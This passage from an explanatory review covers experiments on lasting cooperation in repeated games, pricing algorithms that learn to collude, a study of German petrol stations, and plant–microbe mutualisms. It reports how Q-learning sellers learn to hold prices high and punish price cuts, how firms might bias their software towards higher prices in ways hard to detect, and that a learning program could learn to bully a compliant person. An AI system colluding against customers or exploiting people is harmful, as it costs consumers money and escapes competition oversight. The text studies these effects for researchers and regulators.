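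More than 80% of players cooperated in the opening round on the first day. Over the first week, players began defecting earlier in each game, as the theory predicts. After day 7, the distribution of first defections stopped changing significantly from day to day. Breaks between sessions partly reversed the shift towards earlier defection. Cooperation in the last two rounds was about 14 to 17 percentage points higher in the first game of a new day than in the last game of the day before.

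Mao and colleagues attribute the stability to 36 players, almost 40%, who hardly ever defected first. These "resilient cooperators" earned less than the others from the second day on. The remaining 58 players became less cooperative over time, but most still cooperated until somewhere between the seventh and tenth rounds.

A calculation with these payoffs shows how such a minority can stop the unravelling. Suppose that a share s of the population never defects first, and that everyone else starts defecting in round m. A player who defects one round before the others earns 2m + 30 over the whole game. One who waits until the tenth round earns 52 against a resilient cooperator and 2m + 26 against anybody else. Waiting earns more on average when

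m < 13 − 2/s

If the share of resilient cooperators, s, is 40%, waiting is the better choice when the others defect before round 8, which is close to where the unravelling stopped. If s is 20%, waiting is better only when they defect before round 3. If s were only 5%, cooperation would unravel completely. The calculation assumes that everyone else defects in the same round and that self-interested players know the shares.

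Cooperation lasted in this experiment because a large minority accepted lower payoffs than they could have earned. The majority could cooperate without caring about their partners, as long as enough of those partners would not defect first. A population of only self-interested players would lack that protection, unless uncertainty about when the game will end keeps cooperation profitable. The experiment cannot show whether the resilient cooperators would have kept this up for years.

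### Forgiving a partner who makes mistakes

Outside the laboratory, people often cannot tell whether a partner meant to let them down. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, reproduced this problem by having a computer randomly reverse some of the players' moves. Players saw the resulting move but not whether their partner had intended it. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8.

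In the main experiment, one move in eight went wrong. A player could pay a cost to give the partner a benefit 1.5 to 4 times as large. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. With higher benefits, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time.

People adjusted to the errors by reacting more slowly. After a partner's first defection, they cooperated in the next round 63–77% of the time, compared with 13–42% in games without errors. About 65% of players used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with 28% in games without errors. Many of the more cooperative players retaliated only after two or three defections. Once cooperation had broken down, they were also somewhat more willing to try it again.

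Waiting for a second defection before retaliating is a sensible way to judge a partner. Suppose that half of all partners intend to cooperate and half intend to defect, and that one move in eight comes out as the opposite of what the player intended. After one cooperation and one defection, the two types are still equally likely. After a second defection, the partner is seven times as likely to be someone who intends to defect as someone who intends to cooperate. A player who retaliates after the first defection would punish many partners who meant to cooperate, while one who never retaliates would be easy to exploit.

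A low rate of errors did little harm to cooperation. When the benefit of cooperating was four times the cost, people cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when one move in 16 went wrong and 59% when one in eight did. People can therefore depend on a partner whose individual moves are somewhat unpredictable, as long as they can still tell whether that partner is willing to cooperate.

Many players kept defecting in every round even when cooperative strategies earned more. Fudenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that people had not fully learned how others were playing. They found little evidence that players forgave out of kindness. When cooperation was clearly profitable, concern for others did not seem to be a key factor in who cooperated or which strategy they used. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, reports that a later team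 repeated the experiment and found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

### What people expect of others

People rarely cooperate when they expect their partner to defect. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, a study that recorded participants' expectations in the Prisoner's Dilemma, found that they did so in less than 3% of decisions in games played once and less than 6% in repeated games. Even participants who gave away more money in a separate generosity test rarely did so.

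Expectations can also decide the outcome when players have nothing to gain by exploiting a partner. In a Stag Hunt experiment reported in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* (2015), Jansson and Eriksson told players whether their partner had a "high" or "low" level of trust and what the partner had heard about them. Both pieces of information strongly predicted whether people cooperated, even when the experimenters had assigned the labels arbitrarily.

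A label can become accurate even if it was assigned arbitrarily. If two players are each told that the other trusts people, and each knows that the other was told the same, both have more reason to expect cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, that expectation can make cooperating the best choice. A shared belief can therefore make a partner predictable even without a record of past behaviour.

It is less clear how people respond when others behave inconsistently. *Human cooperation in groups* (van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 240 participants chose how much of 20 points to contribute to a group of four. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the members. Participants then stated what they would contribute in ten hypothetical situations. In some pairs of situations, the other three members gave the same amount on average,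 but the spread of their contributions differed. For example, all three might give 10 points, or they might give 0, 10 and 20.

On average, people gave less when the others' contributions varied more. About 40% consistently gave less or the same, 25% consistently gave more or the same, and 20% gave more in some comparisons and less in others. The remaining 15% did not respond to the variation. These figures leave out 22 people who gave the same amount in every situation. People who gave more in response to variation had contributed 72% more in ordinary rounds than those who gave less.

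The experiment shows that people react differently to unequal contributions, but it did not test whether they avoid relying on unpredictable partners. Participants faced no uncertainty because they knew exactly what each of the others would give in a situation. The contributions varied between people, not over time. A contributor also got back only half a point for each point given, whatever the others did, so a self-interested player would have given nothing in every situation. The results therefore do not show how far a drop in a partner's reliability would reduce cooperation.

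People may become less willing to reciprocate cooperation over time. A common explanation for the decline of cooperation is that many people cooperate only if others do, and they give less as they encounter free-riders. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, tested whether people keep following the same rule while their beliefs change. A significant fraction of those who had reciprocated cooperation became unconditional defectors during the experiment, and few changed in the opposite direction.

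Whether cooperation can recover depends partly on why people stopped cooperating. Someone who has only lost confidence in others should cooperate again once others do, but someone who has become an unconditional defector will not respond and may exploit a partner who tries to restart cooperation. When people change in this second way, their past reactions are a poor guide to their future ones, and their responses become less predictable as cooperation declines.

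Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that learning to act in one's own interest only partly explains why cooperation declines. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed group loans in Sierra Leone for five years. If a group did not repay its loan in full, every member lost access to future credit, so each borrower depended on the others. The paper traces a key part of the long-term decline in cooperation to departures from rational behaviour that varied systematically over time. In games with a known end, by contrast, cooperation unravels because people gain by defecting earlier.

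### People paired with learning algorithms

When a person and a learning program play together, each has to work out how the other will react. One program, S++, first calculates a set of strategies for the game, then learns from experience which to use. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, the strategies include a best reply to the partner's past behaviour, a cautious strategy that secures the highest guaranteed payoff, and several compromises backed by threats of punishment.

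Some of these compromises are fairer than others. In one 15-round game, both players want the same set of blocks. The program can propose taking turns, insist on always getting the better set, or let its partner always have it. Its choice depends on what has worked with that partner, so a self-interested program of this kind could learn to cooperate, but it could also learn to bully a compliant person.

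Its successor, S#, can also exchange messages with people. In *Cooperating with machines*, players could send messages from a fixed list at the start of each round. The messages were "cheap talk", meaning that sending one did not reduce the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Earlier research showed that people rely on such messages to establish cooperation. Most learning programs cannot use them, because their internal calculations do not correspond to anything a person would understand.

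Messages could make a program's reactions easier to predict. If a program warns that it will retaliate, its partner doesn't have to defect to find out. But a program that always cooperates could send the same warning, so the partner has reason to believe it only if the sender's earlier messages have matched its actions.

Whether a message is believable also depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, −5 and 2, a player who plans to act alone gets 2 whatever the partner does, so they gain nothing by falsely promising to hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains if a false promise persuades the partner to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an earlier experiment in which people reached the better outcome in Stag Hunts when one player could send a message before playing.

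### Language models as players

Language models can play these games too. With prompting alone, a model can adapt only through in-context learning, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied a population of language-model agents that passes strategies between generations, while Piche and colleagues (2025) and Segura and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models in social dilemmas. These studies' results are not covered here, and the findings above on whether cooperation lasts apply only to people.

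A prompted model that cooperates may be reproducing its training text, which probably includes discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and advice to play tit-for-tat, rather than pursuing its own payoff. Researchers can check this by changing the payoffs and the continuation probability while keeping the rest of the game's description the same. If the model cooperates just as often when defection is the only equilibrium, self-interest cannot explain its behaviour. If it cooperates less often, it may be responding to the payoffs, although it could also have learned that pattern from text.

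A test of whether the cooperation lasts would also need many games and a record of every round. In the easy eight-round game, people's cooperation in the opening round rose for most of the experiment, while their cooperation in the final rounds was disappearing.

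## Pricing algorithms in simulation and in real markets

Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Each could earn more for a while by undercutting the other, but if both do so, both earn less, so their market is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Economists call sustained cooperation of this kind collusion. Many firms now leave pricing to software, so self-interested learners may already be cooperating in real markets. Competition law mostly applies to explicit agreements, so it may not cover programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating.

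### A simulated market with two sellers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round, each program chooses one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. If each sets the price that maximizes its own profit given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.93.

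Under the demand formula, each seller earns 0.34 a round at the joint-profit price and 0.22 at the competitive price. A seller that defects from the joint-profit price by charging 1.66 raises its own profit to 0.41 and leaves the other with 0.20. With these profits, grim trigger can sustain the high price if the discount factor is at least about 0.4, and the programs used 0.95.

Both programs use Q-learning and store the two prices from the previous round. Each program keeps an estimate for every price it could set after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, or 3,375 estimates in all. Each update moves one estimate 15% of the way to its target.

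At first the programs choose prices at random. In the main experiment, the share of random choices falls to 67% after 100,000 rounds and to 2% after a million. A run ends when neither program's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain, which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at the highest joint profit. It averaged 85% over the 1,000 runs of the main experiment, and between 70% and 90% when they varied the learning and exploration rates. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Programs that gave little weight to the future gained much less (16% at a discount factor of 0.35), and so did programs without memory.

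### The forced price cut

To test why neither program undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues took pairs that had settled on high prices and forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program then lowered its price to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the cut. In most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The cut lowered the forced program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

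Calvano and colleagues made one program cut its price to test how predictably the programs would respond, which could not be seen from a record of steady high prices. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and then forgive them. Grim trigger never appeared, probably because a single random price would have ended cooperation for a long time.

### High prices without a threat

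Programs can also keep prices high without any threat of retaliation, because of how they learn. Suppose two Q-learners without memory play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, and both estimate the value of each action at about 1.5. If one starts defecting, the other soon does too. Defecting now gives each only 1, so their estimates for defecting fall. Their estimates for cooperating don't change while neither cooperates, so cooperating soon has the higher estimate and both return to it. This looks like defection, retaliation and a return to cooperation, but each program has reacted only to its own payoffs.

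In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza call a mechanism of this kind spontaneous coupling, because the two programs' estimates become statistically linked. Spontaneous coupling cannot fully explain the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' market, because programs without memory earned little more than competitive profits there.

Whether Q-learners collude also depends on their initial value estimates and how much they explore. *Self-play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues) shows that Q-learners playing against themselves learn to cooperate if those estimates are optimistic enough. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

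Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) challenge the punishment account most directly in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched learning off and repeated the forced price cut. The result held, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then forced one program to raise its price instead. In 960 pairs, the other program lowered its own price in response, much as it did after a cut, and prices then returned to their old level.

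In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. They also returned in 70% of trials with pairs of random strategies, though this took about 14 rounds, compared with five for the trained pairs. The return is therefore weak evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues had found that 92% of their runs led back to the usual prices from any starting point, and they saw this as a sign of robust cooperation. They also pointed out that after a small forced cut both programs cut further, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back.

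A rule that reacts to every change can still deter price cuts, so the more serious problem is how much a better-informed rival could earn against it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against each program's fixed strategy. These plans earned 17.5% more on average than continuing as before. In all but one pair, at least one of the two programs could have earned more by changing its strategy.

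The forced price cut doesn't test such plans, because the program returns to its old strategy right after the cut. Suppose that, in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a partner answers a defection by defecting for one round and then cooperates again whatever happened in that round. With a discount factor of 0.95, cooperating for two rounds earns 5.85. Defecting once and then cooperating during the punishment earns only 5, but defecting in both rounds earns 5.95, which is more than cooperating.

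According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues had already shown that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can pass the forced price-cut test. Den Boer and colleagues argued that a proper test would have to check every possible deviation. Calvano and colleagues did compare each strategy with the best reply, and found that about half of their main runs were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check covered only single changes from the usual prices. Their own programs were also trained for less time, with interruptions. When they trained five pairs until the strategies were stable, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%.

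Each program's response is regular enough to make a simple price cut unprofitable, but a rival that could predict all of its responses would often have reason to undercut it. Cooperation in these pairs therefore depends partly on neither program being able to predict the other well, and this won't change because both have stopped exploring.

Punishment and poor exploration may each explain some cases of collusion. Dou et al. (2025) found that some AI traders in simulated financial markets learned to collude through strategies triggered by price changes. In markets where such strategies cannot work, the traders still colluded because of a self-reinforcing bias in their learning.

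### When a bias towards cooperation pays

A firm could also build some leniency into its software. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, asks whether a self-interested firm would want to. His learners cooperate whenever

estimated value of cooperating + b > estimated value of defecting

where b is a bias that each player chooses for itself. In his main example, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1, exploiting a cooperator 2.5 and being exploited −0.5. The learners have no memory of past moves, explore in 10% of rounds and start out defecting. These are some of his results, averaged over 90 runs of 10,000 rounds:

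| First player's bias | Second player's bias | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 74% |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 19% |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 87% |

Without a bias, the learners spend most of their time defecting, and they escape only if both happen to try cooperating at about the same time. A small bias makes such escapes more likely and helps cooperation survive a few bad rounds. The player who adopts it gains less than its partner but still does better than before. If both use a bias of 0.04, or both use 0.06, neither gains by switching to any other bias that Compte allowed.

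A bias of 0.08 is too generous. An unbiased partner discovers that it can defect most of the time and still meet cooperation, so it has no reason to cooperate. Two players who both use 0.08 do very well together, but each would earn slightly more by dropping its bias. (The difference, 1.89 against 1.87, is small for an average of simulations.)

When the payoff for being exploited is 0.5 instead of −0.5, learners escape from defection more easily, and neither gains from a bias over 100,000 rounds. Leniency matters more when chance affects each player's payoffs separately, because the two players then rarely become ready to cooperate at the same time. Under these conditions, unbiased learners cooperated with each other in only about 8% of rounds, but learners with suitable biases earned as much as players with predictable payoffs.

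Compte also tested a version of Calvano and colleagues' market with learners that never stop exploring. Unbiased programs were stuck at the competitive price 60% of the time, and each firm gained by biasing its program towards higher prices. He warns that regulators might struggle to detect such a bias. His model assumes that firms can identify the best bias from a short list, perhaps by comparing versions of their software, and it does not include rivals designed to exploit leniency.

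### Collusion with a new partner

Two pricing programs that learn to collude with each other usually stop colluding when either is paired with a program it didn't train with. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs separately, switched learning off and exchanged partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that the new pairs returned to competitive prices on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each program had learned to deal only with its original partner.

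Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in their own population. On a scale from the competitive price (0) to the joint-profit price (1), the average price fell from 0.669 with the original partner to 0.134 with a new one. It fell just as far when both programs had previously settled on the same price, so disagreement over the price did not explain the fall. Each program's strategy was well trained only for the few situations that arose with its old partner.

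The programs also failed to keep cooperating with a partner that followed a clear rule. When they faced grim trigger, starting from the high price, 77% of them undercut it within four rounds and were then punished permanently. By contrast, learners that train against varied partners can work out what kind of partner they have.

Pricing programs that keep learning can restore cooperation after a change of partner. When Calvano and colleagues swapped the programs' partners and let them continue learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and then rose again. The programs settled in less than a tenth of the time they had first taken, at a somewhat lower profit. Replacing a competitor's software may therefore disrupt collusion only temporarily. In a market where one seller kept entering and leaving at random, the average gain was below 60%, and price cuts were often profitable.

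Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that collusion carried over to new partners if each program remembered only its own last price. Such a program cannot react directly to a rival's price cut, so this form of collusion probably doesn't rely on punishment.

A simple punishment rule might transfer as well. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people could hand their pricing to a Q-learning program that had finished training. It charged the high price if both sellers had done so in the previous round, and punished a deviation with one round at the competitive price. A person can learn this rule from a few rounds of play, but the irregular strategies in the larger simulated market are harder to learn that way.

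### Other algorithms and language models

Most of these results come from Q-learning, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms use it widely to set prices. Q-learning is also slow. The hundreds of thousands of rounds it needs to learn would take years if each round lasted several minutes.

Newer methods can reach collusive prices faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic learning, which can choose any price instead of one from a list. His programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable, a much lower share than for Q-learners. Longer deviations might still have been profitable in some of these cases, as they were against the Q-learners.

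Rivals in a real market may also use different methods. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes an experiment that paired a Q-learner with a deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-learner's table of estimates with a neural network and learns faster. The deep Q-network exploited the Q-learner, and the two did not collude.

Language models that set prices may not need a long period of random prices, because they start with whatever they learned about pricing and competition from their training text. Two sellers using the same model might also coordinate more easily, even if they have never interacted, because both start with similar expectations. Researchers could test this with the forced price cut and the exchange of partners, which only require running the models and observing their prices.

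### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour that suggested a station had adopted the software. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available.

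Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, the gap between price and cost. For example, a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by a chain's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, because a chain-wide decision depends less on conditions at any one station.

In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues report that adopting pricing software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely become better at judging what customers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. The 2020 version reports that where there were two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. MSI (2024), which hosted a talk by one of the researchers, puts the increase at 30% in markets with two or three stations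 when all of them adopted it. If a station's margin had been 8 cents a litre, its customers would pay about 2.4 cents more per litre.

Programs that have learned to cooperate could produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Two programs that quickly match each other's prices could make undercutting pointless without learning anything. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a shorter article about the same study, suggest that firms buying software from the same supplier may be colluding. They conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition".

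The timing of the increase can help separate these explanations. Programs that follow a fixed matching rule should raise margins soon after both stations install them, while programs that have to learn to cooperate should take longer. But a delay would not prove that the programs had learned to collude, because managers might have changed the settings as they became familiar with the software.

Researchers cannot tell from the prices what a program would do after a price cut that nobody has tried, and they cannot force a station to make one. Even a real price war would be hard to interpret, since a rival might have cut its price because of a local change in demand. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand the software and test it in a simulated market. The authorities would have to test competing stations' programs together, because a program that colludes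 with its usual rival may look competitive against an unfamiliar one.

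## Partnerships between species that last or break down

Plants have traded with soil fungi for more than 400 million years. The fungi live in and around plant roots and supply phosphorus and other nutrients in return for carbon. Mutualisms like this one, which benefit both species, are the longest record of partners adapting to each other.

*Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) describes three ways a mutualism can break down: one species starts exploiting the other, a species switches to a new partner, or it goes back to living without a partner. Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues mention examples of each in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (2018). Some parasitic moths descend from pollinators, some plants replaced birds with insects as their pollinators, and other plants came to rely on the wind. Switching resembles partner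 choice, but it happens over many generations.

In a 2006 review, the biologists Sachs and Simms concluded that mutualists seem to return to independence more often than they become parasites. Werner and colleagues cite similar results for bacteria, which rarely stop being mutualists and, when they do, are more likely to become free-living than parasitic.

Biologists draw such conclusions by using family trees of living species to infer how their ancestors probably lived. *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* (2011) points out weaknesses in this method. Its own tree covers only a small and probably biased sample of bacteria, and the same bacterium can help its host in some conditions and harm it in others. *Orienting the Interaction Compass* gives an example from North American grassland, where a grass gains from its fungi in soil that lacks phosphorus but not in soil that lacks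 nitrogen.

Family trees also show how a partnership ended but not why. A plant that abandoned its fungi because they had become parasites would count as a return to independence. If exploitation drove both partners to extinction, the partnership would not be counted at all, because neither left living descendants.

### Plants that stopped trading with fungi

Werner and colleagues used family trees to study when plants permanently lose their partnership with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, the group with which seed plants originally traded. For 3,736 plant species, they recorded whether the plant had these fungi and whether it had a substitute. A substitute could be another root partner, such as nitrogen-fixing bacteria, or another way of getting nutrients, such as trapping insects. They then estimated how often plant lineages had moved from one combination to another:

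| Original fungi | Substitute | What happens over evolutionary time |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Stable, and almost certainly the ancestral state |
| Yes | Yes | Less stable |
| No | Yes | Stable |
| No | No | Unstable, with all known cases less than 30 million years old |

Plants completely lost their original fungi about 25 times, and the losses lasted only where the plants had a substitute. Pines, for example, switched to a different group of fungi more than 200 million years ago. Plants with neither the original fungi nor a substitute probably die out or soon regain the partnership, though some may have partners that nobody has identified yet.

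Some plants gained a substitute for their fungi while they still had them, which made the fungi less necessary. Others lost the fungi first and survived because a substitute evolved quickly. The first sequence matches the Stag Hunt, where a better outside option makes relying on a partner less worthwhile.

The pattern held even when Werner and colleagues assumed that a quarter of their records were wrong, but it cannot show why a substitute became worth having in each case. For carnivorous plants, the University of Oxford's *Plant relationships breakdown when they meet new ‘fungi’* suggests this happened because some bogs contain so few nutrients that even an efficient fungus cannot supply enough.

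The 25 losses are a minimum, because the count excludes plants that dropped one species of these fungi but kept another. Not every loss led to independence, since some plants took on new partners and others came to live as parasites on other plants or on mycorrhizal fungi, which is closer to exploitation.

### How richer surroundings change a partnership

A mutualism can turn into parasitism or competition without either partner evolving. Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding*, showed this with two strains of yeast. Each strain overproduces and leaks an amino acid that the other cannot make. One supplies leucine and the other supplies tryptophan.

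The researchers grew the strains together and separately, with different amounts of both amino acids in the growth medium. Every day they diluted the cultures tenfold, so a strain had to multiply tenfold a day to keep its numbers up. Comparing each strain's numbers with and without its partner gave seven stages as the supply increased:

| Stage, from poorest to richest supply | Strain that needs tryptophan | Strain that needs leucine |
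|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Dies out | Dies out |
| Mutual dependence | Survives only with its partner | Survives only with its partner |
| One-sided dependence | Can survive alone but does better together | Survives only with its partner |
| Optional mutualism | Can survive alone but does better together | Can survive alone but does better together |
| Parasitism | Does worse than alone | Does better than alone |
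| Competition | Does worse than alone | Does worse than alone |
| Exclusion | Survives | Dies out |

The experiments lasted only about a week, and a model in which the strains never change predicted the same sequence. The relationship could become parasitic without either strain starting to give less. The free amino acids made the partner's contribution less valuable, while the strains still competed for everything else they needed.

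Hoek and colleagues also found a way to recognise an approaching collapse. In poor conditions, the ratio between the strains settled quickly and their total number settled slowly, whereas in rich conditions the total settled first. An observer could therefore learn about the state of the partnership without separating the partners.

Jeff Gore, who led the research, warns in MIT News' *A mutual breakdown* that the two strains have nearly identical needs. Clownfish and anemones, which protect each other, compete for much less and may never drive each other out.

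Hardship can also break up a partnership. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids. Under stresses that threatened both partners, the mutualism broke down and self-sufficient bacteria evolved. The two experiments are compatible if the kind of hardship matters. A partner becomes more valuable when there is a shortage of what it supplies, but a stress that weakens the partner also reduces its ability to supply anything.

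### Whether giving less pays

Over longer periods, selection can change how much each partner gives. Biologists disagree about whether it generally favours giving less.

*The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) presents the traditional view that selection pushes each partner to invest as little as possible. Bever (2015) applies this view to the microbes on plant roots. Helping the plant puts a microbe at some disadvantage, so microbes that help less should become more common unless something prevents it.

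Two mechanisms could keep a microbe cooperating with its host. In partner fidelity feedback, the benefit a microbe gives its host comes back to that microbe because the two stay together. In partner choice, the host rewards its better partners or withholds resources from worse ones. Biologists call this withholding "sanctions".

Sanctions become necessary when many strains of bacteria share the benefit of helping a host. Suppose a strain gives up 1 unit of resources to help its host, and the host's extra growth returns 3 units to the bacteria on its roots. If only one strain lives there, it gains 2 units by helping. If ten strains share the return equally, the strain that helped gets back 0.3 and loses 0.7 overall, so a strain that gives nothing does better. Helping is worthwhile again if the host directs the return to the strain that helped. Plants can do something like this, since Bever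 reports that they allocate more to their most efficient partners.

Sanctions resemble tit-for-tat but need less information, because a plant can respond to how much a root partner is supplying now. Sørensen and colleagues cite an argument that reciprocity cannot explain most partnerships between species because it requires individuals to recognise each other and remember past encounters.

Frederickson (2017) and Jones and colleagues (2015) doubt that cheating is such a general threat. Jones and colleagues propose calling a poor partner a cheat only if its behaviour raises its own fitness (its success in surviving and reproducing) above the average and lowers its partner's below the average. There are many examples of poor partners, but these biologists find little evidence that such partners gain by giving less. A fungus that supplies little phosphorus, for example, may simply be growing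 badly.

### A trade that needs no sanctions

Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, tested whether trade could last without sanctions or partner choice. In their model, one plant and one fungus stay together for ten rounds. Both need carbon and phosphorus, but the plant is good at gathering carbon and the fungus at gathering phosphorus. Whichever resource an organism has less of limits its growth. With X and Y as the sizes of the plant and the fungus, their growth in each round is

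plant: the smaller of αX + εY and (1 − γ)X

fungus: the smaller of (1 − ε)Y and βY + γX

Here α is the plant's own ability to gather phosphorus, and β is the fungus's own ability to gather carbon. The plant gives away a share γ of its carbon, and the fungus gives away a share ε of its phosphorus. A negative share means taking from the partner.

Suppose the plant can't gather phosphorus and the fungus can't gather carbon, so α and β are zero. If both start at size 1 and give away half of what they gather, both grow to about 58. If the plant gives only 40%, the fungus grows more slowly and soon has less phosphorus to return. The plant ends at about 43 and the fungus at 38. Giving less hurts the plant because it can't use all the carbon it keeps.

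Selection can also make the partners increasingly harmful. Suppose each can gather the other's resource fairly well, with α and β at 0.8. Both reach about 613 if each gives the other 10%, 357 if they don't trade, and only 202 if each takes 10% from the other. A plant that then doubles what it takes reaches 246, because its weakened fungus takes less from it. Plants that take more therefore spread, even though the fungus falls to about 33. When selection favors taking more on both sides, the damage escalates until one or both populations die out.

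Grasso and colleagues simulated the evolution of trade for 231 combinations of the two abilities, α and β. In 66% of the combinations there was a stable arrangement that benefited both sides, in 8% the arrangement moved between mutualism and parasitism, and in 25% there was no arrangement. A mutually beneficial arrangement existed whenever both abilities were at or below 75%, but no arrangement lasted when either reached 95%. This again suggests that partnerships are less secure when a partner can manage without them.

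These percentages overstate how safe trade was. An arrangement counted as at least semi-stable if even one of the 36 simulations that began there stayed there for 500 generations. Even for combinations with a stable arrangement, many simulations that began from other arrangements ended in extinction.

The model shows that selection does not *always* favour giving less. It is weaker evidence of how often this holds for real partners, because its plant and fungus can never leave or take a second partner. Real plants trade with several fungi, and real fungi with several plants, so the return on a contribution may go to others. A plant may also lose nothing by giving away surplus carbon, whereas bacteria use a lot of energy in nitrogen fixation, which turns nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. The case for sanctions is therefore stronger for nitrogen fixation.

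### Clover and its bacteria after 33 years of fertiliser

Clover provides carbon to nitrogen-fixing bacteria called rhizobia, which live in swellings on its roots known as nodules. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to this partnership where plants had another source of nitrogen. At a research station in Michigan, six plots had received nitrogen fertiliser since 1989, and six neighbouring plots had not.

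In 2022, the researchers took 48 soil samples and added a little of each to pots of clover seedlings in a greenhouse. The 288 seedlings received no fertiliser, so they relied heavily on their bacteria for nitrogen. After eight weeks, plants with microbes from the fertilised plots had grown 55% less above ground.

In the fertilised soil, the type of bacterium that dominates clover nodules was only about a third as common, so some seedlings may have failed to find a partner. The bacteria were also worse partners. A version of their symbiosis genes that earlier work had linked to poor plant growth was more than 28 times as common in nodules.

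Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to having fewer good bacteria and half to the inferior genes, but the evidence for an even split is weaker than this suggests. The estimated effect was 0.44 standard deviations for having fewer good bacteria and 0.25 for the inferior genes, and the second estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two effects did not differ significantly, but with only 48 soil samples the study could easily have missed a difference. A separate comparison did find that plants grew significantly less when the inferior genes dominated their nodules.

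The study measured the growth of the clover, not the success of individual bacteria, so it cannot show whether bacteria gain by giving less. The inferior genes may have spread because fertilised clover stopped penalising poor partners. Bedwell and colleagues mention this possibility among others, including competition from different soil bacteria. The partnership had not ended, since clover still formed nodules. But if the fertiliser stopped, the clover in these plots would have to rely on fewer and poorer partners.

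### How a species comes to need its partner

In other partnerships, one or both species have instead lost the ability to live alone. This can happen because a partner makes some of a species' own abilities unnecessary.

Suppose an insect makes a nutrient that its bacteria also supply. A mutant that has lost the ability saves a little energy and has 1% more offspring, but it dies if it has no bacteria. The mutation spreads if

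(1 − u) × 1.01 > 1

where u is the chance that an individual has no bacteria. The bacteria must therefore be present in at least about 99% of individuals. If the mutation saved 5%, about 95% would be enough. (The calculation assumes that individuals lose their bacteria independently. If every insect lost them in the same year, a single bad year would eliminate the mutants.) Dependence therefore evolves more easily when a partner is reliably available, even though no insect makes a forecast.

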